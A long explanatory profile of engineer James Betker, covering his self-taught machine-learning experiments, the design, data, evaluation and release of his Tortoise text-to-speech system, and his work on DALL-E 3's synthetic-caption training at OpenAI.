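# James Betker: from the Tortoise text-to-speech project to OpenAI's image and audio models

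## A software engineer who learned machine learning in his spare time

James Betker is a software engineer who taught himself machine learning at home. He spent most of his career working on ordinary software, at Google and other companies. In 2020 he began publishing notes on his spare-time projects, and by 2022 one of them had become Tortoise, an open-source text-to-speech system he built largely alone. OpenAI hired him that year, and he went on to work on the image generator DALL-E 3 and on GPT-4o, a model that takes in and produces speech as well as text. His path is interesting mainly because he wrote about it as he went, including the failed experiments, so readers can see where he got many of the ideas he brought to OpenAI.

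Most of what is known about the early years comes from his blog, Non_Interactive. In *What is Non-Interactive?*, he explains the name as a phrase he coined for his love of automation. He thinks the best program does a tedious job out of sight until people can hardly imagine working without it. His blog posts are good evidence of what he was trying at the time and what he made of it, but weaker evidence that a method works, since nobody reviewed the experiments and he tells readers to expect "few citations, few empirical results and little mathematical rigor". Several of the 2020 posts under his username, jbetker, carry a second date of 1 January 2021, apparently the day of a later edit, so the wording may not be quite the original.

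Code is a more reliable record than memory. A public repository shows what he built and, where its history survives, when he built it. A later copy of his training software, *Deep Learning Art School*, preserves an edit of 23 October 2020 that introduced the project's name, two months before he announced it on the blog. Papers describe methods and results that other people can check. OpenAI publishes lists of contributors and their roles with its models. These show that the company credits him with part of the work, but not how the ideas arose.

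### Basic concepts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. A generative model is trained to produce new images, sound or text that resemble its training data.

Many generative models work on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In text, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. Software can also turn pictures and sound into tokens, each standing for a small patch of the picture or a short stretch of the sound. An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that produces a sequence one token at a time, predicting each from those before it. The GPT models behind ChatGPT are autoregressive transformers. Betker once illustrated the idea with the sentence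 "A cat got stuck in a tree", a summary of a longer text. To predict "stuck", the network can use only the longer text and the words "A cat got".

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been mixed into real images or sounds. To make something new, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Both methods are slow because the network has to run again for every token or every step.

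### Career before OpenAI

Betker described his education in the blog's first post, *Learning to Learn* (2020). He entered the University of California, Santa Barbara, as a biology major with an interest in psychology and psychiatry, and switched to computer science two years later. A year after that, he came across books on machine learning in the library. By the end of the year he had written a small neural network in Java that recognised handwritten digits decently, using a collection he had assembled himself. It represented each neuron as a separate object and passed signals through them one by one, whereas modern code multiplies whole matrices. He seriously considered a master's degree in the field, but he could not see how to apply it in a job, and he accepted a good offer in software instead.

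According to his guest biography on the Perspectives Podcast, Betker has over 15 years of software engineering experience. The biography names Garmin International, which makes navigation equipment, alongside Google and OpenAI, and lists aviation and embedded systems (software built into devices) among his fields. It gives no dates, so it is unclear how long he worked at Garmin. In *I've Joined OpenAI* (2022), Betker writes that he has left Google and "finally stepped into the ML industry", which suggests that he did not count his work at Google as part of that industry. He adds that his new employer will pay him for work that already takes up most of his free time.

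He had come back to machine learning in 2016 and got serious about it in 2018, when he took Stanford's online courses, did the homework "religiously" and graded himself. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), he recalls dreaming of AI agents almost nine years earlier, in the same period. The change of field was not easy for a programmer, and he compared it to learning a language built on a different paradigm. He was struck by how often the better method was to give the machine less pre-processed data and let it learn more on its own.

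### From news summaries to old television

In his first write-up, *Fine-tuning XLNet For Generation Tasks* (March 2020), Betker adapted an existing language model, XLNet, to summarise BBC news articles. A graphics card (GPU) with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold only 256 tokens of an article at once, so he cut each article into chunks of that size and passed the model's internal memory from one chunk to the next. He put the reference summary at the end of the last chunk and trained the model to predict it word by word.

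He then checked whether the memory mattered. For an article about North Korea, the adapted model produced "North Korea says it carried out a nuclear test on Wednesday." Without the memory, the same model wrote about atmospheric sampling by neighbouring countries, from which a reader would learn little about the main event. He chose this one example himself and judged quality by eye. "A data scientist I am not," he warned. He also put the code online in a repository named *Non-interactive NLP*.

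Betker then turned to images. He owned a large collection of *Good Eats*, an American cooking programme, in VHS quality, and wondered whether machine learning could make the episodes look better on a modern screen. Hobbyists and researchers were already doing similar things. *Decrappification, DeOldification, and Super Resolution* (Antic, Howard and Manor, 2019) had shown one method that coloured silent films, improved family photographs and sharpened microscope images. Betker later wrote that he began "on a whim" at the beginning of 2020. His earlier account, *Diving into Super Resolution* (2020), puts the start at the outbreak of the pandemic in North America, a little over three months before July, which fits better with the date of the XLNet post.

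Super-resolution means enlarging a picture and filling in plausible detail. The training data is easy to make by shrinking good pictures, and a network is then trained to reverse the shrinking. Betker started from ESRGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network makes images and a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. Betker soon found that large images didn't fit in his graphics card's memory, so he had to train on small crops, which leave out surroundings that would help the network reconstruct blurred areas. Textures came out well, but the network did poorly on hair and eyes, where the small picture held no detail at all.

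He also thought that training a network on super-resolution might force it to understand the content of images, just as language models acquire much of their ability by predicting the next token.

### The training code and what he learned with it

Every time Betker tried a new idea, he had to change the program that trained his networks, and each change broke his older experiments. He therefore rebuilt mmsr, an existing super-resolution trainer, so that a text file of settings described each experiment and the core code stayed the same. He announced the result in *Deep Learning Art School (DLAS)* (2020) on 26 December. He writes in the documentation of *DL Art School* that some of his GANs used more than 15 separate losses and two discriminators without any special code, and that most models would train on mid-range graphics cards with 8 to 11 gigabytes of memory. He admitted that he had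 written no tests for it because he had never expected it to be so useful.

With this tool he could try out other people's methods quickly, and he published three posts in the first eight days of January 2021. One proposed a way to reduce the distortions that GANs add to an image. Another, "SRGANs and Batch Size", discussed how many examples a network should process before each update to its parameters. Papers in the field recommended 4 to 16. Betker found that larger batches improved every super-resolution model he had trained, almost in proportion to batch size between 16 and 128, and that the gain was permanent, not just a result of faster training. His published evidence is thin, consisting of a plot of two otherwise identical models at batch sizes 16 and 64 and an anecdote about a week of wasted training. He also described three ways to fit large batches on a small graphics card, all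 of which he had built into his code.

The third post, "Training SRFlow in DLAS (and why you shouldn't)", now under *DLAS Super Resolution*, reported a negative result. SRFlow is a reversible network. In the forward direction, it turns a sharp image, given its low-quality version, into a block of numbers that should look like random noise. In reverse, it turns fresh noise and a low-quality image into a sharp one. It needs a single loss, while GAN methods usually combine several. Betker found that its results looked better than those of networks trained for pixel accuracy and lacked the usual GAN artifacts. But each training step took about four times as long as with ESRGAN, a 24-gigabyte card ran out of memory on images of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and faint blocks appeared in smooth areas.

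He then looked for a deeper fault. Using the original SRFlow model for enlarging faces eightfold, he shrank a random face and ran the model backwards with zeros in place of noise, which produces the face that the model treats as most likely. The result lacked fine detail. To find out where the detail had gone, he plotted the numbers that the network assigns to the original sharp face. In a well-trained network of this type, those numbers would be indistinguishable from noise, but the structure of the picture was still visible in them. He concluded that the network had never learned to turn noise into fine detail and had left the detail in the numbers.

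His test face came from a photo collection called FFHQ, while the model's name refers to another, CelebA. This mismatch could explain some of the leftover structure, but probably not all of it, since Betker saw the same pattern in the SRFlow networks he trained himself. He wrote that he had very likely done something wrong somewhere, and he put his findings to the authors. He accepted their explanations but still thought the method much less useful than its rivals, and he went back to GANs.

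### Switched convolutions

By this time Betker was designing his own network components. He later wrote on Non_Int that neural network architectures fascinated him from 2019 to 2021. *Switched Convolutions*, a research paper he published in April 2021, is the most developed product of that interest.

A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, slides a small grid of parameters, called a kernel, across the picture and does the same calculation at every position. Adding parameters greatly increases the computation, because each one is used at every position. Betker proposed giving the convolution several kernels and using only one at each position, chosen by a small additional network called the selector. Language researchers had done something similar with "mixture of experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any given input. Without correction, the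 selector tended to choose a single kernel for the whole picture, so Betker added a step that evened out the use of the kernels over the last 256 outputs.

For the main test he used a VQVAE, a network that compresses an image into a grid of integers and rebuilds the image from them. He trained an ordinary VQVAE until it stopped improving, replaced four convolutions in each half of the network with switched convolutions that had eight kernels each, and trained it further. The loss fell by 20%.

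The other tests went less well:

| Network | Result with switched convolutions |
|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-50) | Slightly worse |
| Segmentation, which divides a picture into regions | No change |
| StyleGAN2, an image generator | Worse |
| Super-resolution | 5 layers competitive with a standard network of 23 |

Betker suspected that his VQVAE had been too small for its data, in which case almost any extra parameters might have helped. He reported no comparison with a plain VQVAE enlarged in some other way, so the 20% is little evidence that switching itself helped. His custom code was also slow, running at about 15% of the speed of a normal convolution. The selectors had mostly learned to find edges, though he had hoped they would separate hair from skin and skin from background. He decided that the method had not shown enough value to justify more work in its current form.

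### Triforce

Betker reused the compressing network from that experiment as the first stage of a much broader plan. In *Triforce*, posted on 3 November 2021 after two years of tinkering, he set out what he called a general recipe for generative models. The recipe has three networks, which he trains separately.

1. A discrete VAE (the VQVAE is one variety) turns the raw material, whether picture, music or speech, into a string of tokens. This shortens the data and keeps its structure.
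2. An autoregressive transformer learns to predict the next token. Since everything is now tokens, text and sound and images can share one sequence, and the order decides what the model produces from what. Text followed by image tokens gives an image generator. Reversing the order gives a model that describes images.
3. A diffusion model restores the detail. The discrete VAE can turn tokens back into a picture by itself, but it loses information and the result is blurry. The diffusion model takes that poor version as its starting point and learns to reproduce the original at full quality.

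Betker did not claim that the architecture was original. He described it as "pretty much OpenAI's DALL E with a diffusion upsampler attached". DALL-E was OpenAI's first text-to-image model, and he thought its pictures almost certainly looked blurred because it lacked this third stage. He gave no measurements to support this, or his statement that the results beat anything he had seen or heard in the literature. He conceded that the combination was about as slow as a generative model could be, but accepted that for the sake of quality.

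Betker applied two ideas from his work on images to sound. The first was tokens, since the methods of language modelling apply to speech once a network has turned it into integers. The second was restoration. The third stage of Triforce is a form of super-resolution, but it starts from a blurry reconstruction instead of an old television frame, and it uses diffusion instead of the GANs he had still preferred in January. Adapting the image methods took some work. While rebuilding Tortoise's diffusion model in the spring of 2022, he fed in the coded speech alongside the noise, as other researchers did with low-resolution pictures. At first the network did not use the codes and produced wordless babble that sounded like a human voice.

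When he published the recipe, Betker was already building a text-to-speech version, which he expected to be "slow and ungodly large" and good enough to read audiobooks. The model needed far more data than his image experiments. He had spent the previous few months gathering speech from podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube. His GitHub account, neonbjb, still hosts a list of podcast addresses that he scraped from Apple's database late that year.

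## How Tortoise works and what one person built

Tortoise reads English text aloud in a voice it imitates from a few short recordings. It grew out of the Triforce recipe. Betker created the GitHub repository on 28 January 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. By late April he had finished a second version, the one described here. He documented it first in *TorToiSe Architectural Design Doc* (2022) and then in a paper, *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023), which he dated July 2022 but posted in May 2023.

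### From a sentence to sound

Suppose a user types a sentence and supplies three recordings of someone speaking, each about ten seconds long. Tortoise splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of only 256 word pieces. It turns each recording into a mel spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency band is over time. A small network reduces each spectrogram to a list of numbers, and Tortoise averages the lists into one. The numbers capture the voice's pitch, tone and pace, even a lisp, along with any background noise. If the recordings come from two people, Tortoise produces a voice somewhere between theirs.

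An autoregressive transformer then predicts speech tokens one at a time from this list and the text tokens. Betker found that always taking the most probable token usually gave a long "uhhhhh" or silence, so Tortoise draws each token at random from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 80%. Even so, the first version regularly got stuck on a single syllable and dragged it out to the end of the clip, though it also produced a lot of good speech.

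Betker solved this by generating many candidates and keeping the best. A separate network, CLVP (contrastive language-voice pretraining), scores each candidate on how well it matches the text. He modelled it on CLIP, the OpenAI network that ranked pictures for DALL-E. CLVP trains on batches of text and speech, and learns to score matching pairs higher than mismatched ones. It works directly on speech tokens, so Tortoise doesn't have to turn every candidate into sound first. In *DALL E for TTS*, the post announcing the first version, Betker wrote that this step "made all of the difference".

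For a few weeks he also used a network called CVVP, which compared each candidate with the reference voice. In April he thought he could hear its effect, though he could not measure it. The version history in a copy of the code, *TorToiSe*, shows that he removed CVVP on 17 May after finding it made no appreciable difference.

Speech played back directly from the winning tokens would be barely intelligible, so a diffusion model restores the detail and produces a full mel spectrogram. Betker first trained this model on the tokens, then switched to the internal values the transformer uses to predict them, which carry more information about the text and its delivery. He calls this change the "TorToise trick" and says it improved quality more than any other decision he made about the diffusion model.

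In the last step, a program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. Betker used an existing one, UnivNet. In his first version, the diffusion model produced the sound wave directly, as he explained in that version's documentation, which survives in *(A fork of) a multi-voice TTS system*. That meant handling far more numbers at every step, and he got better results by having the model stop at the spectrogram.

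### A ten-second clip in numbers

Digital audio is a series of measurements of the sound wave, called samples. Most of Tortoise works at 22,050 samples per second. The spectrogram has one column for every 256 samples, and a VQVAE, the kind of compressing network Betker had used for images, turns every four columns into one token:

- 10 seconds × 22,050 = 220,500 samples
- 220,500 ÷ 256 ≈ 861 columns
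- 861 ÷ 4 ≈ 215 tokens

Each token is one of 8,192 possibilities and takes 13 bits to store, so the whole clip fits in about 350 bytes, compared with 441,000 bytes as ordinary 16-bit audio. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so making the sequence 1,024 times shorter cuts the number of comparisons about a millionfold, which makes the problem manageable. The transformer has room for 604 speech tokens, or roughly 27 seconds, and a script splits longer texts into sentences.

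Tortoise is slow because it has to predict so many tokens. The speech software company Coqui later added Tortoise to its toolkit, and its documentation page, *Tortoise*, lists a default of 16 candidates. At that setting, a ten-second clip takes about 3,440 token predictions, and Tortoise throws away 15 of the 16 results. A graphics card can work on several candidates at once, but it has to produce each one's tokens in order.

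With the paper's settings, the diffusion model then takes 64 steps and runs twice at each one, once with the transformer's output and once without it, for a total of 128 runs of a large network. At each step, Tortoise multiplies the first result by three and subtracts twice the second, which exaggerates whatever the text and voice contributed.

Betker names his speech projects after plants and animals of the Mojave Desert, and he chose the tortoise as a joke about speed. In his model card, *TorToiSe*, he warns that a medium-length sentence takes about two minutes to generate on a K80, an old Nvidia graphics card. According to a later version of the documentation, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *tortoise-tts*, Tortoise can produce ten seconds of speech in about three seconds with 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

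### Data and transcripts

Betker started with two public collections, LibriTTS and HiFiTTS, which together hold 896 hours of transcribed speech. He added 49,000 hours of audiobooks and podcasts scraped from the web. He cut the recordings wherever the speaker paused for half a second and kept pieces of 5 to 20 seconds. He then used networks he had trained himself to remove clips with music, noise, echo, poor sound or several people talking at once. A lack of disk space kept him from collecting more.

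This was a lot of speech for 2022. In January 2023, when Tortoise had been public for most of a year, Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft published *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*. They had trained their system, VALL-E, on 60,000 hours of speech, which they called hundreds of times more than existing systems used.

Betker's own figures for the amount of training data vary. The announcement of the first version gives 18 million clips averaging four seconds, or about 20,000 hours. His sample page, *tortoise v2 examples*, gives "millions of hours", which must be a mistake, since the model card and the paper both give about 50,000.

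Most of the recordings had no transcript. In *Batch speech transcription with ocotillo* (2022), Betker calculated that a commercial service would charge $40,000 to transcribe the 30,000 hours he had at the time. He instead wrote his own tool, ocotillo, using wav2vec2, an open speech recogniser from Facebook. Ocotillo transcribed the collection in under four days on three graphics cards, more than 300 times faster than playing the recordings.

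He also trained the recogniser to add punctuation, which such systems usually leave out. Commas, quotation marks and exclamation marks affect how a person reads a sentence aloud, so a speech generator needs them. Tortoise learned mostly from the recogniser's transcripts, including their mistakes. Betker cites a 2% word error rate for the best versions of wav2vec2 but gives no figure for his own recordings.

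### The computer in the basement

In *My deep learning rig* (2022), Betker writes that he owned 16 graphics cards, all bought at list price during a shortage. He trained Tortoise on a server with eight RTX 3090s, cards made for gaming. A second server had seven, and he rented it out to pay for electricity and parts. Both stood in a utility room in his basement. The room regularly reached 100°F (38°C) until he built an enclosure of cinder blocks and sheet metal, with fans to draw out the hot air.

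He kept all eight cards in one machine because fast connections between machines were too expensive. This limited the size of his models, since the cards have to exchange more data as a model grows. He valued the computer at about $15,000.

| Network | What it does | Parameters | Training examples, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQVAE | Turns spectrograms into speech tokens for training | Not stated | 360 million |
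| Autoregressive transformer | Predicts speech tokens from text | 420 million | 119 million |
| CLVP | Ranks the candidates | 67 million, later enlarged | 80 million |
| Diffusion model | Produces the spectrogram | 292 million | 65 million |

Training took "several months" according to the model card and about a year according to the paper. The longer figure may include earlier attempts. Betker trained the VQVAE in batches of 8,192 clips and found that larger batches gave better results, as he had with super-resolution.

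The networks were small by OpenAI's standards. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and DALL-E has 12 billion. Betker noticed that his transformer did about as well on clips it had never seen as on its training clips, which suggested that it was too small to make full use of the data. He expected a larger version to be much better and invited any "ethical organization" with enough computing power to work with him on one.

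### How good was it?

In the paper's conclusion, Betker claims that Tortoise "outperforms all previous TTS models in realism". The paper prints no scores to support this.

Researchers usually test synthetic speech by asking people to rate it. Betker thought this too slow and costly, and impossible to do while a model is training, so he built a set of automatic measures and published them as *TTS Scores*. One uses CLVP to measure how well a recording matches its text. Another uses CLVP to compare a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. The third measures how much worse wav2vec2 performs on generated speech than on real speech. These measures can help a developer compare settings, but the CLVP scores are a poor way to compare Tortoise with other systems, because Tortoise uses a CLVP network to choose its output and so has an advantage.

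Betker also posted Tortoise samples next to clips from Tacotron 2 and Microsoft's NaturalVoice. He picked the best ones by hand, but on the same page he published the full set they came from, 20 texts in 18 voices, so that listeners could hear the failures too. He warned that the comparison was "not actually fair", because the other two were fast systems trained on 24 hours of a single voice.

A proper listening test came three years later, when Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025), in *TTSDS2*, compared 20 open systems released between 2022 and 2024. They recruited 200 native English speakers, who rated speech from audiobooks, YouTube videos and children's conversations on a five-point scale. Some of the average scores were:

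| Speech | Naturalness | Similarity to the original voice |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 3.70 | 4.37 |
| E2-TTS | 3.41 | 4.37 |
| MaskGCT | 3.28 | 4.39 |
| Tortoise | 3.22 | 2.73 |
| XTTS | 2.77 | 2.57 |

Tortoise came sixth for naturalness in a test by Minixhofer and colleagues. The margin of error was 0.16 either way, so the exact rank means little, but the result is impressive for one of the oldest systems tested. Tortoise was much worse at imitating a particular person, and came thirteenth. The test may slightly underestimate this ability, because it gave each system one recording of the speaker, and Betker recommends at least three.

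Betker ends the paper with a list of things he would change. He had trained CLVP only on clips of up to 13 seconds, which he thought was probably why it ranked longer ones badly. He had also left a standard component out of the diffusion model, which in hindsight he called "a poor design decision." And he could have trained everything for longer.

### How far he built it alone

Betker is the paper's only author. In the model card, he writes that he built Tortoise by himself on his own hardware and that his employer at the time, Google, had no part in it. Nothing in the code or the paper suggests that anyone else helped design or train it.

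He did rely heavily on published work, and he has been open about it. In *I've Joined OpenAI*, he lists what Tortoise owes to his new employer:

- OpenAI had published its hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and he used them for the VQVAE, the transformer and the diffusion model. Finding good ones takes many expensive trial runs, and he says the project would have been a "non-starter" without them.
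- The transformer is an ordinary GPT model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, had written the code to OpenAI's specifications.
- The way the VQVAE, transformer and CLVP work together comes largely from DALL-E.
- Much of the diffusion code is OpenAI's, and writing it himself would have taken months.

In the paper, Betker also credits the independent programmers Phil Wang and Kim Seonghyeon, who had written versions of several components he used. He thanks Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI for their diffusion research, without which he "would still be in GAN hell".

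Betker himself collected and cleaned the data, adapted DALL-E's design to speech, added the reference recordings and the "TorToise trick", and got the whole system to train on one computer. He could do this much alone only because large laboratories had published their methods.

Other people contributed to Tortoise after its release. Ecosyste.ms lists 49 contributors to the code, with Betker responsible for 151 of the 288 recorded changes and Manmay Nakhashi for 49. It lists Betker as the only contributor to Ocotillo.

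### What he released and what he held back

Betker released the trained networks and the code to run them under a licence that allows commercial use. He kept the training data private because many of the recordings lacked permissive licences. At first he also withheld the details of how he had trained the models, for safety reasons.

Tortoise worked better than Betker had expected, and he began to wonder whether it was "an ethically unsound project," since people could use it to impersonate others. He gave several reasons for releasing it anyway. It was good at reading books and poetry but not much else. The training data did not include public figures, and he thought its imitations of them would not fool most people. He kept the training method to himself because more data and a larger model could probably remove both limits. He also argued that if a "tinkerer" with a bachelor's degree and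 a $15,000 computer could build this, any determined company or government could too, and he preferred that the public know what was possible.

The listening test partly supports his view that Tortoise was a weak impersonator, although the test used ordinary speakers. The statement about public figures is harder to accept, since nobody could check 49,000 hours of scraped podcasts and audiobooks by ear. He also supplied several ready-made voices with the program and told users they would recognise many of them. The labels on his sample page include "deniro", "freeman" and "jlaw".

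Betker also published a detector, a network that estimates the probability that a clip came from Tortoise. It correctly classified every file in the project's own folders of samples and voices. That test was easy, and it shows little about how well the detector works on recordings that someone has edited or compressed to hide their origin. Betker told users to treat the result as a "strong signal" and warned that it could be wrong in either direction.

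Betker withheld the training method at first but soon published it. The paper gives the batch sizes, learning rates and network dimensions in enough detail for a skilled reader with a similar collection of speech to try to reproduce Tortoise.

### What others built on it

By May 2025, about 14,000 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked) the project. Enterprise DNA, a training company, later listed 14,852 stars. Stars show interest more than use. Work on the code had nearly stopped by then, with the last update in November 2024.

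Coqui's work is better evidence of Tortoise's influence. The company thanked Nakhashi for helping to bring Tortoise into its toolkit, and praised the model's expressive speech and voice cloning while warning that it was "very slow". Coqui then released its own system, XTTS, which supported 13 languages at release. The slides *Tortoise-TTS*, from June 2025, quote Coqui's description of XTTS as "Built on the Tortoise" and show what changed. XTTS keeps the speech tokens and a GPT-2 transformer of similar size, but replaces the diffusion model and UnivNet with one small network that turns the transformer's internal numbers directly into sound. This removes one of the two slow stages, although listeners in the 2025 test found XTTS less natural than Tortoise. The slides place a newer system, IndexTTS, next in the same line.

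*MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) and *MagpieTTS-LF* (2026) still cite Betker's Tortoise, though a citation does not mean that they used any of its design.

Open speech synthesis has moved well past Tortoise. In the 2025 test, listeners rated the best systems as close to the speaker's voice as a second real recording of the same person. In side-by-side comparisons, they had no clear preference between real speech and speech from a system called Vevo. Some leading systems, including E2-TTS, no longer produce speech one token at a time.

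The gap between open and commercial systems is less certain. CodeSOTA's *Text-to-Speech, focused*, a web leaderboard, describes it as nearly closed, but takes many of its scores from vendors and from separate listening tests. Minixhofer and colleagues warn that such scores are not comparable, because the listeners and the questions differ. Their own test used only short clips, since many of the systems could not generate more than 30 seconds at once. Tortoise had a similar limit in 2022, and *MagpieTTS-LF* was still addressing the problem of longer speech in 2026.

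## What OpenAI's papers and contributor lists show

Betker joined OpenAI as a research engineer in the summer of 2022. He announced it on 28 October in a blog post under his username, jbetker, saying he had meant to write it a few months earlier. On 10 June 2023 he wrote on the blog that he had been at OpenAI for "almost a year", which is consistent with a summer start.

He called the position his dream job, and his one complaint was that he had to use a Mac. Computing power was a large part of the attraction. He had eight graphics cards in his basement, and now he had access to "a couple hundred" on a very fast cluster. He would work closely with some of the field's leading people on products unrelated to advertising, recommendations or classification. He also liked the independence, writing that the lead researcher on a project largely decided what became of it, including whether to turn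 it into a product or release the code.

Betker does not say in the post how OpenAI came to hire him. Tortoise may well have helped, but he mentions it mainly to show how much it owed to OpenAI's research.

### DALL-E 3

In *DALL-E 3*, posted on 23 September 2023, the week of the release, Betker called the new image generator "a labor of love" that he, Aditya Ramesh and Gabriel Goh had worked on for a little over a year, so he must have started on it within a few months of joining OpenAI. Ramesh and Goh had both worked on the first DALL-E, whose design Betker had borrowed for Tortoise.

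*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* describes one part of the work. The paper lists 15 authors, with Betker first and Ramesh last, and a footnote marks Betker, Goh, Li Jing and Ramesh as equal contributors. The credits in OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* list the same four people under "Core research and execution", but with Goh first. Betker's place as first author is therefore weak evidence that he did more than the other three.

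The paper focuses on how well DALL-E 3 follows prompts, meaning how closely its pictures match the user's request. Earlier image generators often ignored words or confused their meaning, and the team blamed the captions in the training data. The paper leaves out most of DALL-E 3's design and how the team trained it.

### Writing new captions for old pictures

An image generator learns from pictures paired with text. Much of that text comes from web pages and is often useless. One photograph of a bathtub came with the words "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and a picture of a quilt with an iron on it came with "is he finished...just about!" Even accurate captions tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the number and position of objects, their colours, and any writing in the picture, so a generator has little chance of learning what those details look like.

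The team's remedy was to train a second model, a captioner, to describe the pictures again. A captioner is a language model that also receives an image. It learns by adjusting its parameters, Θ, so that each token of a caption becomes as probable as possible, given the tokens before it and the image. In slightly simplified form, training maximises

L(t, i) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁; F(i); Θ)

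Here t is the caption, tⱼ is its j-th token, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. F(i) is a compact numerical summary of the image i, produced by CLIP, the OpenAI network that inspired Tortoise's ranking step. The team used a summary because an image has many thousands of pixel values, too many to process efficiently.

The first captioner was accurate but left out details, much like the web captions it had learned from. The team trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and the resulting model wrote "short synthetic captions". They then trained another copy of the first captioner on long captions that also covered the surroundings, style, colours and visible text. This version wrote "descriptive synthetic captions". They used both versions to caption every image in the collection.

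The short caption for the bathtub was "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The descriptive one added three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant. More detail also leaves more room for mistakes. The short caption for another picture mentioned a jar of rhubarb liqueur, while the long one described pieces of rhubarb "waiting to be pickled", so at least one of them must be wrong.

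A generator trained only on synthetic captions might depend on their quirks, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop, and then do badly with ordinary prompts. The team therefore had the software choose at random, with fixed odds, between the original and synthetic captions each time an image came up in training.

An image generator trained on long descriptions works best with long prompts, but most people type short ones. The team therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt first, with instructions to produce between 15 and 80 words. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a scene in which a large bird swoops over a sunlit field and the scarecrow appears to tremble. GPT-4 also correctly interpreted a badly misspelled prompt as a request for a small boat. Some of DALL-E 3's skill at following prompts therefore comes from GPT-4. People who used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT got the rewriting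 automatically.

### Did the captions help?

The team trained three diffusion models of the same design on the same images. The first was trained with only the original captions, the second with 95% short synthetic captions, and the third with 95% descriptive synthetic captions. Each trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 2,048 images, or about a billion images counting repeats. The team then generated 50,000 images with each model and scored them using CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100, and a higher score means a closer match.

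Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the one trained without them when the team used the original captions for this test, and much better when it used descriptive captions. The paper gives these results only as curves, and the scale on the chart for the original captions covers less than a point and a half.

The small gain is the more convincing of the two, because a test with original captions should, if anything, favour the model trained only on those captions. The other test used captions from the same captioner that wrote captions for the training data. The experiment also used CLIP both to summarise images for the captioner and to score the finished pictures, so the scores may favour pictures with features that CLIP detects.

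A further experiment compared mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. The 65% model was so far behind that the team dropped it midway. Among the others, a larger share of synthetic captions always gave a better score, though only by fractions of a point. The team reported no model trained on 100%, so it is unclear whether the remaining 5% of original captions helped. The scores are roughly two to three points higher than in the first experiment, although the team describes both as tests with original captions. It does not explain the difference.

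### DALL-E 3 and its rivals

The team trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. DALL-E 3 was also larger than the experimental models and had several other improvements, which the team lacked the time and computing power to test separately. They warn readers not to attribute its results to better captions alone.

| Test | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
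| CLIP score, short captions | 32.0 | 31.4 | 30.5 |
| DrawBench, original prompts | 70.4% | 49.0% | 46.9% |
| DrawBench, prompts expanded by GPT-4 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Right colour on each object | 81.1% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Right shape | 67.5% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Right texture | 80.7% | 63.7% | 55.2% |

DrawBench is a set of prompts designed to be difficult for image generators. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images marked each picture as correct or incorrect. The team found that it did no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, particularly counting, so they also had people judge the images.

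The human raters saw two pictures side by side and chose one. For prompt following and style, the team wrote 170 captions typical of what users ask for. To test coherence, meaning whether the objects could plausibly exist, they switched to 250 captions of real photographs, because raters had been marking down imaginary scenes. Three people judged each pair. The team turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

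| Question | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 5.2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt following | 153.3 | −104.8 | −189.5 |
| Style | 74.0 | 30.9 | −95.7 |
| Coherence | 71.0 | 48.9 | −84.2 |

On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that raters would prefer DALL-E 3 to Midjourney about 82% of the time for prompt following, 56% for style and 53% for coherence. The large lead calls for some caution because raters judged prompt following against the long captions from GPT-4, the kind of text DALL-E 3 had learned from. OpenAI published the pictures and prompts from all these comparisons, so others can check the raters' judgments.

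### Failures that began with the captioner

Betker and colleagues trace several of DALL-E 3's faults to the model that wrote its captions. The captioner did not reliably describe where objects stood, which made DALL-E 3 unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". The captioner also gave plants and birds incorrect species names, sometimes even when the correct name was printed on the drawing. As a result, DALL-E 3 could not reliably draw a species named in a prompt, such as the plant "Arum dioscoridis". These faults are hard to reconcile with an earlier statement in the paper that there is "no downside" to synthetic captions.

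The team made sure that the captioner recorded prominent words in pictures, and DALL-E 3 learned to put text in its images. But it often dropped letters or added extra ones. The team suspected T5, the network that processes the prompt, because it receives tokens that stand for whole words and don't show how they are spelled.

Two features of DALL-E 3 resemble Betker's earlier work. It learned from captions that another model wrote, and with ocotillo Betker had already used one model to write training text for another, accepting its mistakes. DALL-E 3's main model works on a compressed version of the picture, and a diffusion network then restores fine detail, such as faces and lettering. This is close to the last stage of Triforce. However, "Improving Image Generation with Better Captions", the DALL-E 3 paper, acknowledges that an earlier image generator had trained on synthetic captions,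 and it does not record who proposed what. Betker may have brought these ideas with him, or his colleagues may already have had them.

OpenAI soon applied the captioning method to video. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the first report on its video generator Sora, says that OpenAI trained a captioner to describe every training video and used GPT to lengthen users' prompts. The report cites Betker's paper as the source of the method. Betker is not among the report's 13 authors, though four of his co-authors are. OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, published in December 2024, says that Sora still used the technique.

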